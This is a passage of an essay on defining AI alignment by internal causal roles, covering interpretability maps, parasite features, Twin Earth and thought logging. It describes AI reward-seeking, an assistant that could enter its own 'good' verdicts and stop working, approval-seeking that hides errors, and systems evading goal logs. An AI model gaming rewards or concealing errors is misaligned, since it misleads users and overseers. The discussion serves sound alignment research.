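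In untrained models with random weights, φ reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% at every model size, from 31 million to 410 million weights. After training, only the models with 160 million weights or more could do the task. The researchers could also fit the algorithm to the smaller trained models, though less accurately than before training.

These results go further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. An untrained model has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the perfect score must come from what φ learned. A researcher who saw only the score would conclude that the model contained the variable.

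The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer φ, the fit was nearly perfect before, during and after this point. With one or two layers, φ reached a perfect fit only later in training. Linear maps came close only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. One natural explanation is that φ had less of the computation to do once the model was doing the task itself. The researchers found linear maps appealing for this reason, but said they could not formalize the intuition.

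φ also failed in some cases. In a version of the same-or-different task from the four-bit example, it scored over 80% on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that stores the first item, it scored about 50% on a trained network with every kind of map the researchers used. They suspect φ was too small. On the mango task, φ did badly when the test sentences used names absent from its training sentences. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model.

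### Forty-five thousand explanations

Simple maps can cause trouble too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used maps in which each variable corresponds to particular neurons and certain ranges of activation count as 0 or 1. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could check every candidate.

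There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues looked for such procedures by two methods:

- They searched for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to read each neuron in those parts as a logical step. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.
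- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations matched the algorithm's variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations are incompatible because they attribute different steps to the network or place the same step in different neurons. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match by the second method.

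Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four tasks. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model performs a great many tasks. However, the researchers also found 3,209 working parts in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to remove the problem.

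Having many explanations is sometimes harmless. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer could ignore the differences among 45,000 accounts of a network if they all included a goal that followed the user's wishes, but not if some included that goal and others included a goal of earning rewards. In that case, under Lewis's original rule, "goal" would name nothing in the network, because more than one set of states would fit the theory.

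She would also have a practical problem if she wanted to monitor the goal, because she would need to know where in the network it is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention need not show where each variable is in the detailed model. To locate the variables, a researcher has to assign each one its own block of the network, and the XOR results show that many assignments may work equally well.

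### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A network's layers mostly work by taking weighted sums of activations, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for later layers to use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this restriction, since linear maps did not fit the untrained language models. But several of the same researchers have since shown that linear maps can also mislead.

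*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that connect two unrelated directions in a model's activations. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. The second makes the model continue with "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. In "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", n is −1 because both subjects are singular.

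A researcher now describes the same activations by g and a new coordinate, m = n − 2g. For the sentence about the man, m is −1 + 2 = 1. She copies g = 1 from the sentence about the woman, keeps m at 1 and converts back. The verb number n is now m + 2g = 3, so the model continues the sentence about the man with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but the connection comes from the definition of m, not from the model.

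The researchers proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They then found one for gender and verbs in a real language model. That rule is implausible, but they found the same problem with a more plausible hypothesis about arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, copying the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a state in Llama 3.1 8B, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map found one that worked well when swapped between inputs.

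Removing the two dimensions that the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence against the supposed carry state, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The same thing could happen in a test for alignment. A linear map could connect a direction that registers what the user wants with an unrelated direction that changes the model's choice. Swaps would then suggest that what the user wants guides the choice. The removal test would help expose the error, because the model would keep serving its users after the supposed goal was removed.

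Linear maps may also miss states that a network does have. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the activations along that direction. No linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that is encoded nonlinearly. But a definition that allowed only linear maps would count a system as aligned even if a nonlinear state could override its goal.

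### Limiting complexity

A theorist could instead allow any kind of map and penalize complicated ones, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and they note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes.

Several papers from 2026 also impose limits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a network's representations with linear maps that are not allowed to lengthen any list of activations. This would exclude maps that work by greatly amplifying a small difference. It would still allow rotations, which never lengthen anything, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also connect unrelated directions. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* acknowledges that a high score can mean very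 little when the map is powerful enough. It allows only a limited set of replacements for parts of the network, then uses swaps to test the resulting smaller network.

A comparison may be more useful than a fixed limit. Hewitt and Liang checked their probes by training them on arbitrary labels, and a researcher can check a map by fitting it to an untrained copy of the same network. The eight-layer φ would fail this check on the mango task, since it scored about the same on the untrained network as on the trained one. A linear map would do better, because its score depended on what the model had learned. The check would not detect the false carry state if that state depends on directions that only a trained model has, so researchers need to run the removal test as well.

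### Judging a map by its predictions

In a revised version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of maps, and they grant that a network implements an algorithm even under a very strange map. Such a map still lets an experimenter control the network's answers by manipulating the algorithm's variables. They deny only that every true claim of implementation explains the network's behavior.

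One of their examples is a second circuit for the same-or-different task. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a map can make the circuit fit the simple model that compares the two pairs. The map requires an odd intervention, though. To change the supposed record of the first pair, an experimenter has to rewire D₂ as well as set D₁.

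Geiger and colleagues think we hesitate to say that this circuit compares two pairs because the description would be a poor guide to what the circuit does next. They propose judging a map by whether it helps predict how a system will handle new inputs, open-ended tasks and further training. The experiment with unfamiliar names by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this proposal, since φ failed when the names changed.

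This standard also handles Assistant 3, which none of the limits on complexity can do. An engineer can mislabel its reward cell "what the user wants" without using a complicated map, but predictions based on that label become false as soon as the company changes what it rewards.

The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' main experiments, φ worked well on new sentences because they used names from its training data. The problem that Santos-Grueiro raised for behavioral tests also applies to judging maps by their predictions, since two maps can agree in every test and differ in a situation that nobody has tried.

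Geiger and colleagues add that the right restrictions may differ between kinds of systems and tasks, and that they depend on what the explanation is for. That is reasonable for an explanation but risky for a safety standard, because a developer could choose whichever class of maps made its system look aligned. The definition would therefore have to name the class in advance:

A system is aligned relative to a class of maps C and a range of situations if and only if some map in C both identifies states x, y and z that satisfy T[x, y, z] and correctly predicts the effects of interventions throughout that range.

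The fifth generalization makes it hard to choose the class C. A narrow class makes it harder to mistake an unrelated state for a good goal, but easier to miss a state that could override the goal. A wide class reverses these risks and can also count against a harmless system. If each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it, and any pattern can count as a state, a critic can find a state that overrides the goal in any network. An auditor could use a narrow class to identify the goal and a wider one to search for interference, and count an interfering state only if some input the system might receive would produce it.

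## Does a causal role settle what a goal is about, and whether it is the right goal?

An engineer may find a state that shapes a network's choices the way a goal would, but still not know what the goal is. Functionalists have the same difficulty with desire. They can describe desires in general as states that reflect a creature's needs and combine with its beliefs to produce action, but a desire for snow and a desire for rain both fit that description. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state is about.

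One functionalist answer is conceptual role semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a state is the belief that it will snow if its causal links to other states mirror the logical and practical links between the proposition that it will snow and other propositions. Someone in that state would expect slippery roads, and would look for the sled if she wanted to go sledding. The belief that it will rain leads to different inferences and preparations.

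### Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, suggests that no pattern inside the head is enough to determine a thought's content, or what it is about. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid in streams and taps looks and tastes like water but has the molecular structure XYZ instead of H₂O. A woman on Earth and her twin there reason in exactly the same way about the stuff they both call "water". Many philosophers think they still have different beliefs, one about H₂O and the other about XYZ. The view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings is called externalism.

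Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that content also depends on how other people use words. Suppose a man complains of "arthritis" in his thigh. In our community the word applies only to ailments of the joints, so he has a false belief about arthritis. A counterpart with the same internal states lives in a community where the word also applies to ailments of the thigh, so his belief is about a different condition and may be true.

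Some philosophers reply that psychologists can often ignore these differences. If the woman and her twin both come home thirsty from a hike and head for the kitchen, the same explanation seems to fit both. These philosophers want functionalists to describe only "narrow content", whatever the twins share. They have not agreed on how to describe it, and others doubt that it represents anything.

### One assistant in two offices

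The same problem can arise for an AI system. Suppose two offices use identical copies of an assistant that prepares spreadsheets. After each job, each copy receives a verdict of "good" or "bad". Each has an internal state, G, that changes with the verdicts and combines with the copy's beliefs to produce its next choice.

People in the first office send the verdict a week later, when they know whether the spreadsheet did what they wanted. People in the second send it at once, based on whether they approve of what they see. So far every spreadsheet has been both correct and attractive, so the two copies have received the same verdicts and G has the same role inside each. An externalist could still say that G is about what the users want in the first office and about what they approve of in the second.

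If someone moved the first copy to the second office, it would gradually learn to polish the formatting and neglect the totals, like the copy already there. Identical systems behave the same way in the same surroundings, whatever an externalist says about their goals. A difference of this kind therefore lies in how each copy is connected to its users, not in a hidden defect in one of them.

G might also be about the verdict itself. An engineer could test this by letting the assistant enter its own verdicts. If it enters "good" and stops making spreadsheets, its goal was never to do what was wanted or to win approval.

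The example works because the assistant has only one source of evidence about its users. If it also read their emails, and corrected a wrong total they had overlooked even when it expected a "bad" for doing so, G would have a different causal role. Language models have a lot of information about people, so researchers can often use a goal's internal role to tell whether it is about what people want or about their approval. They can't do this when every signal that reaches the model would be the same in both cases.

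### Roles that reach into the environment

Functionalists can reply by including the environment in the causal role. In what Block calls "long-arm" theories, inputs and outputs are things in the world, such as water or lemons, instead of activity in sensory and motor nerves. The twins' states then have different roles, because H₂O causes one woman's beliefs and XYZ causes the other's.

The definition of alignment by causal role already uses a "long-arm" role, one that extends outside the system, because its first generalization mentions what the principals want and not just what they type. The copy in the first office could satisfy this generalization while the copy in the second does not, although their weights are identical. "Aligned" would then describe a system in a particular setting. An auditor would have to check how users' wishes reach the system, for example by giving the users a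 task that needs different totals, without changing their taste in formatting, and seeing whether G eventually changes.

A long-arm theorist also has to decide how far into the world a state's causal role extends. In the first office, what people want causes their approval, their approval causes the verdict, and the verdict causes G. All three are causes of G, and if an engineer holds the verdict fixed, G stops responding to the other two. The causal chain alone therefore doesn't determine which of them G is about.

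### Logging a system's beliefs and desires

In the draft paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks researchers to recover complete beliefs and goals from a network. He calls these propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude, such as believing or wanting, toward a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Researchers need to find more than active concepts, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They also need to identify the attitude, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. The words "reward" and "bias" that researchers found in the model with a hidden objective don't show which attitude the model has, because a model can think about reward without wanting it.

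Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that records another system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, a simple log might contain the goal of winning, the judgment that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log might be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or those that match a search.

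The idea goes back to 1974, when Lewis asked how one could work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem a year earlier but allowed only facts about behavior. Nobody has all the physical facts about a brain. Engineers have nearly all the relevant facts about a network, but they lack a theory for working out from those facts what its internal states are about.

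Chalmers observes that existing theories of what a state represents rely mostly on the information the state carries and how the system uses it. Geiger and colleagues also apply both criteria. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone, because the information criterion works less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and a state's use often doesn't settle what it represents.

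He then assesses four methods as ways to build a log:

- **Causal tracing.** Researchers disrupt a model's processing of "the Eiffel Tower", then restore parts of it to see which bring back the answer "Paris". By editing a middle layer, they made a model place the tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower, so the new "belief" was fragile. The method also handles only one fact at a time.
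- **Probes.** These can read the positions of the pieces from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with one that detects which belong together, and recovered propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. Training such probes requires knowing which propositions are true, which is much easier in a miniature world than in the real one.
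- **Sparse autoencoders.** An autoencoder with 34 million units found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but the method finds concepts more readily than propositions. A unit labeled "sycophancy" may also show only that the model is flattering someone, which it could do without having the concept of flattery.
- **Chain of thought.** A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences and may state its goals. However, it often omits or misdescribes the processes that produced the answer.

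The first three methods are weakest when applied to goals. A researcher training a probe for beliefs about Othello can check each label against the board, but there is usually no independent record of a model's goals. The exceptions are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have particular goals, and a probe that works on those may not work on goals that arose by accident.

Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with Twin Earth. A log could take facts about the environment as input, it could record only narrow content, or it could use environmental facts where they are available and otherwise rely on descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". The spreadsheet assistant's goal might be described as "whatever makes people here send 'good'". This description is true in both offices, and an auditor could use it to predict correctly that the assistant would change its work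 if someone moved it. But it doesn't show whether users are getting what they want now, so the auditor needs the environmental facts as well.

Chalmers thinks even a good log would not guarantee safety, because a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade it. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat might have. This makes logging easier to define but leaves open whether language models have anything as stable as human desires.

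### Do language models have beliefs, desires and intentions?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide this question in two. They ask whether language models have internal representations of the world, and whether they have robust dispositions to act. On the first they answer yes, after comparing the models with five conditions from the philosophical literature:

| Condition on a representation | Some of their evidence |
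|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes read the squares of an Othello board with an error rate of 1.7% |
| It affects behavior | Editing the state of a square changes the moves the model predicts |
| It supports familiar patterns of reasoning | In judging whether an object is a mop, GPT-4 gave more weight to its structure and use than to why someone made it, as people do |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Given numerical codes for reds only, GPT-3 could predict codes for blues |
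| A process of selection produced it | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error |

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention unfavorable evidence. Models that learn "A is B" may fail on "B is A", and the Othello model may choose moves with thousands of narrow rules. They treat the conditions as matters of degree and allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them to some extent.

They give no separate verdicts on beliefs, desires and intentions. Nearly every theory defines these states partly by dispositions to act, so the question remains open for all three. Coding agents are the best case for answering yes. An agent that writes a plan, edits several files, runs tests and revises the plan when they fail seems to have beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to follow its plan.

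Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The first is that the user's prompt sets the agent's goal. This is a weak objection, since employees also get many of their goals from other people, and an aligned system is supposed to take its goals from its principals. The second is that each session starts without memory of the last, but this doesn't apply to agents with a lasting written memory. The third is more serious. Training may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a unified set of goals, and a patchwork may contain no state that plays the role of a goal.

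They think instability may be the greatest threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behavior so much that it is hard to attribute one goal to it. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so one might want to win at chess and another to write a poem. Another is that the varied behavior serves a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If the second reply is correct, the model has a goal, but perhaps not the one its developers intended, because an answer can please a user without giving her what she wants.

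Goldstein and Levinstein think the question should be easier for philosophers who define beliefs by internal roles than for those who rely on behavior. Researchers can inspect all of a network's internals, but they don't yet understand most of what they see.

### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goals objectively, whether from behavior or from internal states. The behavioral measure it mainly criticizes comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Given a utility function, which scores outcomes, they measure how well a system's behavior fits the hypothesis that the system is trying to get a high score. If reaching the cheese in a maze scores highly, a mouse that heads straight for it fits the hypothesis well, unlike one that wanders at random.

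If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and random wandering looks no different from a search. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviors tie. The empty maze is therefore a bad test, but a researcher can put the cheese back and watch what the mouse does.

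The same answer works for their example of a maze in which every move takes the mouse into a black hole, because the researcher can add a way out. They also imagine a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, though they concede that the proof may already exclude it. A definition by causal role excludes it, since a stone has no internal state that would take it toward cheese in any maze.

Another of their objections concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want it now or later. It might only want to stop being hungry. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by swapping the cheese, delaying it, or feeding the mouse first. She can never describe the goal completely, because there will always be distinctions she hasn't tested. But an incomplete description can still be objectively true. The mouse's goal may also be vague,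 and that vagueness would be a fact about the mouse. For safety, the researcher mainly has to distinguish goals that would lead to importantly different actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the maze. If the mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle to studying many interacting AI agents. A researcher could script the second mouse's moves and measure the first's responses, but the results might not hold when both move freely. Still, Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

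To argue against mechanistic measures, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then gave the networks' raw weights to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable because networks can realize each goal in so many ways.

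The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Functionalists expect one role to have many realizers, so they would not expect a single pattern of weights to identify that role. The second classifier had no data from running the networks, and nobody intervened on their activations. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

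Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point by citing work on mice whose brains track progress through a task, apparently without representing a particular end state. A researcher who looked only for a representation of the end state, such as reaching the cheese, could miss the mechanism that gets the mouse there. A definition by causal role could count a pattern of progress-tracking states as x, but an explicit goal would be easier to find.

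Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can observe how the agents persist or respond to norms without attributing goals to them. This could reveal dangerous behavior before release. However, they acknowledge that the way people use AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation may not resemble later use. They also accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

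### When a part goes wrong

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples closely resembles Twin Earth. A mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If someone puts a yellow sponge in the maze, the mouse runs to it. The mouse has made a mistake if its goal is cheese, but not if its goal is anything yellow. The causal role of its goal includes the run to the sponge either way, so that role does not settle whether the run was an error.

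In general, a causal role alone doesn't determine whether something is working properly. A heart that stops pumping blood has a different causal role, but calling it defective requires a standard for what hearts are supposed to do. Many philosophers take that standard from history. On their view, a part's function is what it does that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, preserved it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar process because it preserves weights that reduce error. Training adjusts weights deliberately instead of varying them at random, but they think this makes no difference.

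A state's history doesn't always settle what the state is about. If certain brain activity helped frogs' ancestors catch flies, its function could be described as detecting flies. But Karen Neander says that similar states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Both descriptions fit the same history if nearly all such objects were edible. Training can likewise leave it unclear whether an AI's goal is about what users want or what they approve of.

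Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying historical theories to language models at all. These theories became credible by explaining animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. Goldstein and Levinstein would reply that representing the world helps a model predict text. They may be right about facts such as the position of a piece in Othello. They are less clearly right about human wishes, because an answer can win approval without giving the user what she wants.

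Historical theories also have trouble with parts that have no history, such as an imagined heart that comes together by chance and pumps as well as any other. One participant in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* calls it a mistake to deny that this heart has a function, because that would miss why we care about functions.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), proposes taking the standard from people's intentions instead. If people design, deploy or use a system to do something, doing it is the system's "deployment function". A part's function is whatever it contributes to that. The people need not know how the part works. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture.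 The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for.

The two theories can disagree about the same system:

| Case | Function fixed by history | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded a state for predicting approval, but the company wants correct answers | The state works properly if it predicts approval | The state fails if it leads to an attractive wrong answer |
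| A network gets useful weights by chance, with no training | None | Whatever its users rely on it to do |
| A company reuses a translation model to detect spam | Helping to translate | Helping to detect spam |
| Criminals use a chatbot to defraud people | Depends on its training | A state that makes lies persuasive works properly |

Deployment functions suit alignment research better in the first three cases. As the ESPP paper argues, interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model will perform or fail in its present use, whatever training rewarded. A historical theory would count an approval-seeking state as working properly, even though the company needs to fix it.

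But deployment functions don't cover every fault. A dormant mechanism that can override a system's goal contributes nothing to the system's purpose, so it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction. It is dangerous because it can stop other parts from working. The account also has to explain how a part can have a function it has never performed. And people may deploy one system for conflicting purposes, as when a company wants a chatbot to keep users subscribed and the users want brief, accurate answers.

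### Which roles should count as aligned?

A system can do exactly what its deployers intend and still do something wrong, as the fraudulent chatbot does. The standard that deployment functions supply comes from the purposes of whoever uses the system, so someone still has to judge those purposes.

In a related dispute in the philosophy of mind, Davidson and others argued that beliefs and desires are defined partly by how they *ought* to fit together, and that no description of causes can establish how they ought to. Some functionalists answer that the principles of rationality describe what people would do under ideal conditions, much as Boyle's law describes an ideal gas. That answer may be adequate for psychologists, who want to describe people, but it doesn't help with alignment, because calling a system aligned is partly a recommendation to trust it.

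Suppose a user tells three AI models to put all her savings into one company's shares. The first acts on what she says she wants, the second acts on what she would want if she understood the risks, and the third obeys its developer's rule against such purchases. With good enough tools, researchers could identify the state that controls each model's choice and predict what would change it, but they could not learn from this which model is aligned. That depends on how much authority the user should have over her own money and when a developer may overrule her.

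Facts can still change people's minds. Someone who is content with a model that seeks approval may reconsider after learning that the state that makes it seek approval also makes it conceal errors. But she reconsiders only because she already thinks concealing errors is bad.

A moral functionalist such as Jackson or Pettit could reply that enough facts would show which property plays the "morally right" role. But people would first have to agree on the moral theory that specifies that role, and they disagree about basic questions such as whether an advanced AI system should always accept correction.

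They therefore need to choose both the required roles and the class of translation maps before auditors test a model, and explain their choice of roles to the people it affects.
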